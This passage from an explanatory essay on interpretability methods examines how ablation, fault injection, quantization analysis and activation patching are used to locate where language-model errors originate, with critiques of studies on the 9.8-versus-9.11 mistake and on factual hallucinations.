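When he wrote, researchers had found preemption in language models, including the Hydra effect, but had not confirmed any case of simultaneous overdetermination. He points out that when an output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

### Removing a community of heads

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) reports a larger test of removing components together. Wang used only the weights of GPT-2 Small to calculate how closely the directions each head writes match those each later head reads. A standard clustering method then sorted the heads into five communities, one of which had 30 heads, including all five of the model's known induction heads.

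Wang tested copying with prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so the drop in the model's loss from the first half to the second measures how well it copies. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this drop. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, while fixing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

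The other 25 heads therefore account for a further 34 percentage points, though Wang describes them as nearly inert individually. Wang concludes that they contain redundant machinery, which tests of single heads miss. This is plausible, but small independent contributions of about 1.4 points per head could produce the same total. Distinguishing the two explanations would require adding up the 25 individual effects, which should total well under 34 points if the heads are redundant.

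In either case, a low score for a single head is weak evidence that the head plays no part in a behaviour. But the result doesn't locate the behaviour in early layers, because each of the five communities spans at least eight of the model's 12 layers.

### Disturbances with a known starting point

These experiments all remove or replace something the model computed itself. Researchers can also deliberately introduce an error at a particular layer to see what happens to it.

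*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) simulated hardware faults by flipping a single bit in one of the numbers a model computes. The study used models with 28, 30 and 32 layers and always selected the most likely next token, so any difference from the fault-free run had to come from the flipped bit. It then varied which layer received this kind of fault, injecting it while the model computed the first token of its answer.

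Accuracy was roughly the same whichever early or middle layer had the fault, and lower when the fault was in one of the last three or four layers. Huang and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, with later layers absorbing the fault before it reaches the output. The effect was modest. On a set of science questions, the 32-layer model Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.2% without faults, between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in any of the first 29 layers, and about 80.3% with a fault in the last three.

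Early faults still lower the model's score by 3 to 4 points, compared with about 5 for the latest ones. The correction also doesn't seem to build up over many layers, since a fault in the first layer, with 31 layers after it, does about as much harm as one in layer 29, with only three after it. A flipped bit may also be easier to correct than a meaningful mistake. It changes one number at random, whereas an early layer that represents Australia as Austria gives the later layers a normal input about the wrong country.

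Quantization disturbs every layer at once. It saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, such as 3 instead of 16, so each weight is slightly wrong. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, ran the original and the quantized model on the same text and compared their internal states layer by layer. They define the error R as the squared size of the difference between the two states, divided by the squared size of the original state. They then split it in two:

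R after a layer ≈ G × R before the layer + Q

Q is the error from the layer's own rounded weights. If G is below 1, the layer shrinks the error it receives from earlier layers, and if G is above 1, the layer amplifies it.

Small differences in G compound over many layers. If an early layer introduces an error of 0.01 and each of the next 20 layers has a G of 1.1, the error grows to 0.067. If G is 0.95, the error shrinks to 0.004.

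Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, quantized to 3 bits. The smaller models kept amplifying the error in their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly preserved it or reduced it slightly. The larger models also introduced less new error at most layers. This fits their test results, in which the smallest model kept 31% of its above-chance performance after quantization and the largest kept 88%.

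Most of the error was inherited in each of the early, middle and late thirds. Accumulation alone can produce this. If 20 layers each introduce the same error and G is always 1, then 95% of the error after the last layer is inherited. The values of G are more informative, but a G below 1 doesn't prove that a layer corrects anything, because R is a ratio and also falls when the original state grows while the error stays the same size.

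Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts in ways that didn't change the right answer, and studied how models sometimes still gave it. They trained a small 10-layer model on number sequences and also tested five existing language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To find where these changes mattered, they copied states from the clean run into the corrupted run, one token position at a time, and measured how much the right answer's logit changed.

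In the first layer of the small model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the intact positions had an effect but restoring the corrupted ones had almost none, because attention had already carried the information to other positions. In the last layers, nearly all the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The larger models showed the same sequence, though the depth at which the effect shifted varied with the task.

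The place where a repair works changes during the computation, so correcting a misread word at a middle layer may have no effect, even though the error started with that word.

Garg and Beck also removed four, six or all eight heads from one layer of the small model at a time. On average, the model still recovered from corrupted input nearly as often as before. They conclude that recovery doesn't depend on the heads of any single layer, but an average over layers could hide a layer that matters. When recovery succeeded, the state at the final position kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with its counterpart in the clean run. When recovery failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer.

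### Why an ordinary error has no reference run

In these three cases, researchers know what the model would have computed without the disturbance, so they can come close to finding an error's origin in the strict sense. A flipped bit changes nothing before the layer where it occurs, so the first difference between the runs with and without the flip marks the origin. Quantization error has no single starting point, but researchers can use the full-precision run to separate the error each layer adds from the error it inherits.

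R measures how far the quantized model has drifted from the reference run, but not in which direction, so it cannot explain a particular wrong answer by itself. A small drift from Canberra towards Sydney can change the answer, but a much larger one cannot if it affects both cities' scores equally. To find the responsible layer, a researcher could restore one layer at a time to full precision and see when the right answer comes back.

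When an undamaged model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, there is no correct run of the same prompt to subtract, so we don't know what layer 5 would have output if the model had been right. The run that produced the error was already at full precision and free of faults, and the same model given the same prompt will compute the same states again.

Garg and Beck face a milder form of this problem, because measuring the drift from the clean run requires the clean prompt, which a deployed system usually doesn't have. So they trained a classifier to predict failures from the model's state after the first layer on the corrupted prompt. Given one prompt that will fail and one that won't, it rates the failing prompt as more likely to fail about 78% of the time. But it can do this partly by detecting how badly the prompt is damaged, and it doesn't identify the component that fails.

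For ordinary errors, researchers have to find a reference for comparison elsewhere. Another model that answers correctly is a poor choice because its internal directions will generally mean different things. A run of the same model on a similar prompt, such as one about the capital of France, is better. But the two runs differ from the first layer onward because the prompts name different countries, and most of those differences are unrelated to the error.

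## Swapping activations between correct and failing runs

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. It is better than ablation for studying early layers because it changes only what differs between the two runs, whereas ablation removes everything a component has written, including what the model needs to produce any fluent text. However, patching early layers can also mislead in its own way.

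### The procedure in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the basic procedure. For an error, the steps are:

1. Choose two similar prompts, one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong.
2. Run the model on both, save its internal states, and record the error margin M in each run.
3. Run the failing prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the output saved from the correct run. The later layers compute as usual.
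4. Record the new margin, then repeat for the other components.

Researchers often use "denoising" for copying a state from the correct run into the failing one, and "noising" for the reverse.

M has to compare the same two answers in both runs. The size of the repair is then

restored fraction = (M failing − M patched) / (M failing − M correct)

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale their results in the same way. Suppose M is +2 in the failing run and −3 in the correct run. If a patch brings the failing run's margin down to −1, the restored fraction is 3/5, or 0.6, and the model now gives the right answer. For the reverse direction, the formula is

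induced fraction = (M patched − M correct) / (M failing − M correct)

Both fractions usually lie between 0 and 1. They can exceed 1 if, for example, a patch restores a component that makes the right answer more likely while one that normally makes it less likely stays inactive.

Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising tests whether a component's correct state is sufficient to restore the right answer, and noising tests whether that state is necessary to keep it. The terms are reversed when applied to the error. If patching the correct state into the failing run removes the error, the component's failing state was necessary for the error. If patching the failing state into the correct run produces the error, that state was sufficient for it. Both conclusions assume that the rest of the receiving run stays as it was.

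The two directions can disagree. Suppose that components A and B are both in their correct state in the correct run and both in their failing state in the failing run:

| | Right answer needs both A and B | Right answer needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A's correct state into the failing run | No effect | Restores the right answer |
| Copy A's failing state into the correct run | Produces the error | No effect |

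A researcher who tests only one direction can therefore miss both components. Self-repair can hide a component in the same way as in the lower right-hand case. Joshi and colleagues also recommend testing both directions.

The direction of patching also affects which layer appears responsible. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a two-layer model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer combines the two words. The other prompt consists of random words. Copying the neuron's output from the Nobel run restores "Prize", but copying the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising shows that the model needs both the head and the neuron.

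The neuron's saved output was enough because it already included the effect of the head's computation. In general, a late component's state from a correct run reflects correct input from every earlier layer. So the early layers may still have caused an error that a late patch repairs.

### Choosing the second prompt

In *How to Think About Activation Patching*, Neel Nanda describes a model as a collection of circuits, many of which run on any given input. Some are very common, such as one that capitalizes the word after a full stop. If a circuit does the same thing in the correct and failing runs, swapping its output changes little, so patching should filter out components that only keep text fluent.

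The choice of second prompt determines which components a swap identifies. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Swapping activations with "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that handle the landmark, while swapping with an Italian version of the sentence identifies those that represent the language. Swapping between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country ..." identifies those that determine which fact the model retrieves.

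Many patching studies use pairs of prompts that the model can answer correctly, so their "corrupted" run isn't a mistake. To study a mistake, a researcher needs a prompt on which the model fails and a close variant on which it succeeds. The two should preferably have the same number of tokens, so that every state in one run has a counterpart in the other.

Another way to make a failing run is to add random noise to the vectors of the important tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped tokens, the peak was between a fifth and a half as high and hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping tokens gave clearer results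 than adding noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the layers inputs unlike any they received in training. In the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, head 0.10 normally helps with sentences about two people by signalling that a name has occurred twice. Under noise, its usual attention pattern largely disappeared, and it appeared to harm the answer. This head receives the noisy vectors directly, and Zhang and Nanda think noise disrupts early layers the most. They recommend swapping tokens instead, which seems especially sound advice for studying early components.

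### Logits, probabilities and damage

Both papers favor measuring a patch's effect by the difference between two logits rather than by the probability of the right answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a patch raises the right one by 2 logits relative to the wrong one. If the right answer was 6 logits behind, its probability rises from 0.2% to 1.8%. If it was 1 logit behind, its probability rises from 27% to 73%. The logit difference changes by the same amount in both cases, but a researcher who measured probabilities would overlook the first. Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

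As with ablation, general damage can shrink the margin and look like a repair. If the margin is +2 in the failing run and −3 in the correct run, a patch that wrecked the failing run and left the two answers level would have a restored fraction of (2 − 0)/5 = 0.4, so a fraction of up to 0.4 doesn't prove repair in this example. Checking the two logits separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise, shows whether the right answer's logit has risen or only the wrong answer's has fallen.

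### Why early patches restore the answer by construction

Before the first layer, two runs that differ in one token have the same residual stream at every position except that token's. Copying the correct run's vector at that position into the failing run makes the two runs identical, so the restored fraction is 1 whatever caused the error.

The restored fraction then stays high until attention has moved the information to other positions, as it did with Garg and Beck's corrupted prompts. A plot of this fraction by layer will therefore show large effects in the early layers for almost any error. The layer where the fraction drops shows when the information moved, but not whether an early layer processed it incorrectly.

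Patching single components reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Zhang and Nanda's GPT-2 XL experiment, the first three layers had large effects. They set these effects aside because the first MLP block strongly influences the model's output on any task. Much of the conversion from a token to a usable vector happens in that block, so copying its output at the changed token is close to copying the token itself.

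If the two prompts contain the same words in a different order, the plot has a different shape, but again partly because of how the experiment is set up. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) rearranged Hindi and Malayalam maths problems without changing their meaning. They chose 65 Hindi and 67 Malayalam problems that Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, solved only in the original order. Then they copied the residual stream at certain kinds of word from the original run into the reordered one. The patches restored the most correct answers between layers 5 and 25, and Nhayakkat and colleagues conclude that these layers play a larger part in the reasoning.

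Each word starts with the same vector in both word orders, so a patch that copies a word's state to the same word in its new position can have no effect at the first layer. It can have little effect near the last layer, because by then the prediction depends mostly on the final position. The effect should therefore peak somewhere in between, even if no layer causes the error.

The kind of word patched is more informative. Patching the words that link a thing to its quantity restored the most answers in both languages. This fits a separate analysis of the model's written reasoning, where the most common error was assigning a quantity to the wrong thing. But the study patched in only one direction, and it didn't copy states from unrelated problems, which would have shown how many answers recover after any disturbance.

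### A null result on rejecting wrong answers

The same logic casts doubt on a finding that no single layer is responsible for a model's response to a wrong answer. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 questions, such as whether a patient on warfarin should take aspirin or acetaminophen for a headache. Marín added either the right or the wrong answer to each question as a single token, then copied the residual stream from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the right answer's logit recovered.

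The average recovery was about zero in the 40-layer LLaMA-2 13B and about 0.2 in the 32-layer Mistral 7B. No layer stood out in either. Marín concludes that single-layer patching does not locate the response in these two models, but says the test might have missed a local mechanism.

However, the two runs are identical before the added token, because earlier positions cannot attend to later ones. Copying the state at the added token therefore recreates the right-answer run, so the recovery must be 1 at every layer. Copying a state at an earlier position would change nothing, so the recovery would be 0. The measured values instead varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of nearly 1, which suggests a fault in the patching or the calculation.

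Recovery at every layer, including the first, is roughly what a valid patch should produce here. Marín thought a valid patch could not do this, and so excluded a third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, that showed this pattern, although its average of 1.38 on one group of questions was too high. The null result is therefore not evidence that the response to a wrong answer is spread across many layers.

### Path patching

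An ordinary patch can affect every later component. Path patching limits the effect to one route, such as from a head in layer 3 to a head in layer 12. The researcher recalculates the layer 12 head's output using the layer 3 head's output from the correct run and keeping all other inputs from the failing run. The researcher then patches only this new output into the failing run.

Path patching can distinguish two cases that ordinary patching cannot, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain. In one, an early head affects the output only through a later head. In the other, the early head also has a direct effect, which the later head strengthens or weakens. Patching the direct path from the early head to the output changes the answer only in the second case.

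Path patching can also find components that ordinary patching misses. Earlier research identified three main heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name to the output in sentences about two people. Using ordinary patching with swapped tokens, Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three. They conclude that finding the whole circuit takes path patching and extensive manual inspection.

The number of paths makes path patching difficult. A model with 32 layers, each with 32 heads and an MLP block, has more than half a million pairs of components in different layers, even without distinguishing token positions. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching the whole residual stream first, then single components, and using path patching last.

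### Gradient shortcuts are least reliable in early layers

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is how fast the margin changes as each output starts to move:

estimated effect = (correct-run output − failing-run output) · gradient of M

The estimate extrapolates the effect of the whole swap linearly from its first tiny step. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that this ignores curvature along the way, so the errors can be large.

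A gradient estimate can greatly understate how much a swap changes attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's, so the first receives 99.75% of the attention. If a swap reverses the scores, the first token's share falls to 0.25%. A gradient estimate gives a fall of only 3 percentage points, because a small change in score hardly affects the share at the starting point.

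*AtP* (2024) identifies this as one of two reasons why the shortcut misses important components. The other is that a component's positive and negative effects can nearly cancel, which makes the estimate unreliable. The shortcut can also overestimate effects. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects of connections between components and were about twice as large as those effects.

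*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports better agreement in general, except notably in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. A change made there passes through more nonlinear steps on its way to the output than a later change does, so there are more places for the straight-line estimate to go wrong. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two states improved the estimates significantly. The shortcut is reasonable for making a shortlist, but a claim about an early component needs exact patches, including patches of some components that the shortcut ranked low.

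### The 9.8 versus 9.11 error

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) applied these methods to a well-known mistake. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger in a prompt of the form "Q: ... A:", it answers 9.11. When the same question ends with "Answer:" instead, it correctly answers 9.8. The change of format supplies a correct run on the same question, which most errors lack.

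Sandoval first followed both runs with the logit lens. They looked similar until layer 25 of 32, where "9" became the top prediction in the working format. Sandoval gives its probability as 22% in one place and 59% in another. In the failing format, "9" had a probability of 0.3% and the top prediction was "both". Sandoval calls this the layer where the error becomes irreversible. But "9" is the first token of both 9.8 and 9.11, so its probability shows that the model is about to state a number but not which one.

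Copying whole layers from the working run into the failing one produced gibberish, such as a repeated "://", both for layers 4 to 15 and for layers 20 to 30. Sandoval concludes that the two formats use incompatible representations. A mismatch between the copied states and the new prompt seems more likely, because copying the entire residual stream, with every position lined up, has to reproduce the working run's next token, however unusual its representations are.

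Copying only the attention block's output made the model answer 9.8, but only at layer 10, about a third of the way through the network. Patches at layers 9 and 11 failed. The reverse patch at layer 10 made the working format fail. For this question, layer 10's attention output passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

At layer 10, the prompt's format tokens accounted for 76% of the attention output in the failing run and 59% in the working run. Setting this share to between 40 and 60% did not remove the error, so Sandoval treats the difference as a symptom of the error rather than its cause.

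Sandoval's reported 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials amount to one success recorded 1,000 times. The model ran at temperature 0, so it always picked the most likely token, and repeating the prompt repeated the same calculation. The reported 95% confidence interval of 99.7 to 100% therefore doesn't measure how often the patch would work on other questions.

Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers:

| Pair | Answer in the failing format | Result of the patch |
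|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Repaired |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Not repaired |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | No error to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | No error to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | No error to repair |

The patch repaired one of the two pairs that failed. Sandoval suggests that the model may split 10.9 and 10.11 into tokens differently. But Sandoval also writes that the patch succeeds whenever the error appears, and the second row contradicts this.

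Layer 10 has 32 heads, and Sandoval reports that copying any eight even-numbered ones repairs the error, while copying seven never does and odd-numbered heads never help. Renumbering the heads along with their weights would not change the model's calculations, so it is hard to see why even numbers should matter. The finding also conflicts with a figure caption, which lists full success for each even-numbered head alone. A pattern this regular could come from code that selects the wrong parts of the attention output, as in the misplaced ablation that Huang found.

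Even if the layer 10 patch works as described, it is unclear what it transfers. It might carry a better comparison of the two numbers, the finished answer, or only the fact that the prompt ends in "Answer:". Copying the state from a question about 3.4 and 3.25 in the working format would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model still output 9.8, the patch would probably be carrying the format, whereas if it output 3.4, the patch would be carrying the answer.

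The error could also originate before layer 10. Sandoval split the model's states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to find recurring patterns. The correct and failing runs shared only about 10% of their features at layer 7, so they had diverged well before the layer where swapping activations repairs the error.

### Other explanations of the same error

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to how models split text into tokens. The number 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", so a model that compares the last tokens will judge it larger than 9.9. This may well be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it if the numbers split the same way in both of Sandoval's formats, since the model fails in only one of them.

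Llama models are fairly good at comparing whole numbers. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit, and the model got 3 to 8% of them wrong, depending on which digit differed. If the model treats the parts after the decimal point as 8 and 11, a later component could be comparing them correctly, and the error would lie in reading them as whole numbers.

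In 2024, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, examined the same model's error neuron by neuron. Neurons associated with Bible verses and with dates such as September 11 were among those influencing the answer, and suppressing such neurons led the model to choose 9.8. The connection is plausible because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8.

Transluce suppressed neurons that reflect what the numbers might mean, while Sandoval swapped an attention output that differs with the format. Both corrected the same answer, so the error can be stopped in more than one place. The two accounts may describe the same process if the question-and-answer format makes the model more likely to read the numbers as verses or dates. One could test this by checking whether the layer 10 patch makes the neurons Transluce suppressed less active.

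### Where a repair works and where the error began

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether patching shows where to change a model permanently. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject's tokens and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP block, to make the model state a falsehood, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

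Edits did not work best at the places patching identified, which is evidence against the idea that patching finds where a model stores a fact. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, facts with larger patching effects were slightly harder to overwrite (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, patching effects were almost unrelated to how well edits worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%.

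These two figures make the contrast look starker than it is. ROME achieved more than 96% of the largest possible change at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for patching to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and patching never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It did best when the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise in the prompt, a task that closely resembles the patching experiment.

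Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at others. Patching shows where a run carries the information, but not where changing the weights would be effective. ROME could insert the same falsehood at layer 1, 13 or 25 with nearly equal success. A wrong answer could therefore originate at almost any depth, and repairing it by editing layer 5 would not show that layer 5 had caused it.

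The same caution applies to repairs by patching. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied models that can perform two operations separately but not together. Each skill was a block of 20 learned vectors placed before the input. One block makes the model move the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another makes it swap neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. With both blocks in the prompt, average accuracy was at most 7.6% in every model tested. When the models applied one skill and then received the result as a new input for the other, accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

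The researchers copied internal states from working runs into failing ones. In the smaller models, this raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases. In 18 of those 19, it also worked better than copying in a state from the wrong skill, so the improvement did not come merely from disturbing the model. On their own, these results could be mistaken for proof that the source of the failure had been found.

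Further tests did not support that. When the researchers fixed one location for each model and measured the logits, patching beat every control in only 7 of 39 cases. Replacing the selected states with their averages changed none of the 32 cases tested, so the researchers found no sign that the models' behaviour depended on those states. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a wider search found a single location that worked in one of eight cases. The paper concludes that a successful restoration proves only that the intervention has an effect, because the original failure may have arisen through a different path in the model.

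## Factual errors and the early layers

Language models often state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct claim that early components cause such errors. It proposes that a model can get a fact wrong either in its early layers, by failing to retrieve it, or in its later layers, by failing to select it.

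### Retrieval errors and selection errors

The proposal builds on earlier research into how models recall facts correctly. When a model processes "The capital of Australia is", MLP blocks in the lower layers add information about Australia to the residual stream at the word "Australia". Attention heads in the upper layers then pick out the requested attribute, in this case the capital, and carry it to the last position.

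If the MLP blocks never supply Canberra, Yu and colleagues call the mistake a "knowledge enrichment hallucination", or retrieval error for short. If the blocks supply both Canberra and Sydney and the attention heads select Sydney, they call it an "answer extraction hallucination", or selection error.

The prompts come from ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements that expresses each fact in several wordings. Yu and colleagues kept only relations with a single right answer per subject, leaving about 80,000 prompts. They counted the most likely token starting with a capital letter as the model's answer, and discarded prompts where the model's top 50 tokens included no such token.

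This procedure makes scoring easy, but the answer it records may not be what the model would have written. If the most likely next word is "the" and "Sydney" ranks fortieth, the procedure still records Sydney as the model's wrong answer. The discarded prompts also differed between models, and for GPT-J they made up more than half of the total.

Yu and colleagues sorted the errors by applying the logit lens to the output of every MLP block at the last token of the subject. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they counted the fact as retrieved and the mistake as a selection error. Otherwise they counted it as a retrieval error. The top 1% is 320 tokens for Llama-2 and 502 for the other two models.

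| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| Prompts kept | 50,682 | 41,387 | 32,477 |
| Right answers | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Retrieval errors (share of all errors) | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Selection errors (share of all errors) | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Even by this count, most of the errors in two of the three models start in the late layers. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more retrieval errors because it has less general knowledge than newer models. But GPT-J answered slightly more of its prompts correctly than Pythia did, so a lack of knowledge can hardly explain why its share of retrieval errors is more than twice Pythia's. The difference in prompts may be part of the reason, as may the lens, which works much better on some models than on others. However, the lens did find the right answer for the vast majority of prompts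 that the models answered correctly.

The threshold can misclassify errors in both directions. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so a block may supply Canberra in a form that the lens cannot detect. The mistake would then wrongly count as a retrieval error. The right answer could also reach the top 1% by chance in at least one of the 32 layers. If its rank in each layer were random and independent, this would happen in 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%, of cases. Ranks in neighbouring layers are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but some errors classified as selection errors are probably retrieval errors. The rule also accepts a match at any depth, so a block in layer 25 can make the "early" retrieval look successful.

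### The three-run test

Yu and colleagues then used activation patching to check whether these components cause the errors. They measured the log of the wrong answer's probability divided by the right answer's, which equals the error margin M. The test has three runs:

1. Run the failing prompt, save the internal states and record M, which is positive.
2. Add random noise to the subject's starting vectors, keep only the noise that makes the model prefer the right answer, and save the states again.
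3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but overwrite one component's output with its output from the first run, and record the new margin.

The MLP outputs were patched at the last token of the subject, and the attention outputs at the last token of the prompt. For retrieval errors, most of the components with a large effect were MLP blocks in lower layers. For selection errors, most were attention blocks in upper layers.

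The description of the third run does not match the rest of the paper. In the third run, a state from the failing run goes into the corrected run. But the text explains the result as if a state from the corrected run had gone into the failing one, and it defines a component's effect as the patched margin minus the original margin. Suppose the margin is +2 in the failing run and −1 in the corrected run. The two directions then give opposite scores:

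| | Component has no influence | Component fully determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected state into the failing run (the explanation) | 2 − 2 = 0 | −1 − 2 = −3 |
| Failing state into the corrected run (the third run) | −1 − 2 = −3 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

An irrelevant component should have an effect of zero, so the formula fits the explanation and the description of the third run is probably a mistake. It still matters which version the researchers ran, because the first tests whether a component is necessary for the error and the second tests whether it is sufficient. The noise cutoff has a similar problem. Yu and colleagues say they kept noise that brought the margin below 1, but the model prefers the right answer only when the margin is below 0.

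### How much of the result the method guarantees

The sorting rule and the patching test are not independent. Yu and colleagues put an error in the retrieval group when the MLP outputs at the subject did not contain the right answer, then found that changing those outputs had the largest effect in that group. In the selection group, the outputs already contain the right answer, so replacing them adds less.

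The depths are also partly predictable, since patches at the subject tend to work in early layers and patches at the last position in late ones, whatever went wrong. The part of the result that supports the proposal is the size of the difference between the two groups, which the method does not guarantee.

The corrected run has a more serious problem. Random noise contains no information about Australia, so it cannot supply the fact that Canberra is the capital and can only disrupt whatever favoured Sydney. Yu and colleagues kept the noise that happened to produce the right preference, so the "truthful" run may be one in which the noise has erased the country's identity and Canberra scores higher than Sydney by chance. Patching from such a run shows where the noise acts, which need not be where correct recall would have differed.

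Averaged over the three models, noise made the right answer overtake the wrong one in 55% of attempts for selection errors and 14% for retrieval errors. Yu and colleagues take the 55% as a sign that the model was one step away from the right answer, but it is also about what you would expect if the noise erased the subject and left the order of the two answers to chance. The 14% is more informative, because a wrong answer that stays ahead when the subject is scrambled probably never depended much on the subject, as when a model gives a well-known city for any capital it cannot recall. This would support the idea that retrieval errors involve little knowledge of the subject.

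Yu and colleagues also looked for differences between the groups that do not depend on internal states. In selection errors, the subject's starting vector was more similar to those of both the right answer (1.17, against 0.47 in retrieval errors) and the wrong answer (1.69, against 0.81). This fits a model that has learned a lot about the subject and confuses two of the subject's attributes. They also report that the model is less certain when it makes retrieval errors, but in their table the average uncertainty is lower for retrieval errors (4.54) than for selection errors (4.76).

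### Repairing both steps by training

If the diagnosis is right, a repair that targets both steps should work well. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on questions it had got wrong, with two extra training objectives. One rewards MLP blocks in a chosen range of layers when the right answer can be decoded from their outputs with the logit lens. The other rewards attention blocks for promoting the right answer over the wrong one. They tested each fine-tuned model on rewordings of the same questions and on other questions it had originally answered correctly.

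| | Natural Questions: reworded errors corrected | Natural Questions: right answers kept | TruthfulQA: reworded errors corrected | TruthfulQA: right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8% | 82.3% | 44.1% | 96.5% |
| Llama-2, with both targets | 47.6% | 95.5% | 48.2% | 95.6% |
| Pythia, ordinary fine-tuning | 37.9% | 89.9% | 34.7% | 96.7% |
| Pythia, with both targets | 46.9% | 92.4% | 45.9% | 93.5% |
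| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.4% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 92.3% |
| GPT-J, with both targets | 43.8% | 89.4% | 49.7% | 95.8% |

The extra targets corrected 4 to 11 percentage points more errors than ordinary fine-tuning and usually preserved other answers at least as well. This is a clear improvement in repair but weak evidence of where the errors began. The training supplies the right answers, so it can add facts the model never had, and Hase and colleagues had already shown that edits at very different depths can change the same fact.

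A more precise test would train on each target separately. If two-thirds of GPT-J's errors are retrieval errors and only a fifth of Llama-2's are, training on the MLP target alone should help GPT-J much more than Llama-2. Rewarding the same outputs in the wrong layers would show whether depth matters.

### A missing fact or a failed lookup

A correctly classified retrieval error may still not originate in the early layers in the strict sense, which requires a component to turn correct input into incorrect output. Whether it does depends on why the fact is missing.

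Suppose someone asks a model for the mayor of a small town that its training text never mentioned. The gap appears in the early MLP blocks, which supply no name, but its cause is the training data. If the training text did name the mayor and the model failed to learn the name, training is still the better explanation, although the gap now reflects how the model learned as well as the data. An early block is at fault in a narrower sense when its weights hold the fact but it fails to retrieve it on this prompt.

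Rewording the prompt can help separate facts the model never learned from facts it learned but failed to look up. If the model names the mayor correctly in four wordings out of five, it must have learned the fact, and the researcher also gets a correct run that did not come from random noise. ParaRel's multiple wordings allow this comparison, but the 1% rule puts both kinds of error in the same group. The associations in retrieval errors are weak, which suggests that many of these errors involve facts the models barely learned.

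When a model has not learned a fact, the best response is to admit it. Yu and colleagues' scoring cannot register such an admission, because it always counts some capitalized word as the answer. Chat models can decline to answer, which raises the question of why they sometimes answer anyway.

### Features that respond to familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signals inside models that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream at the last token of the name into features.

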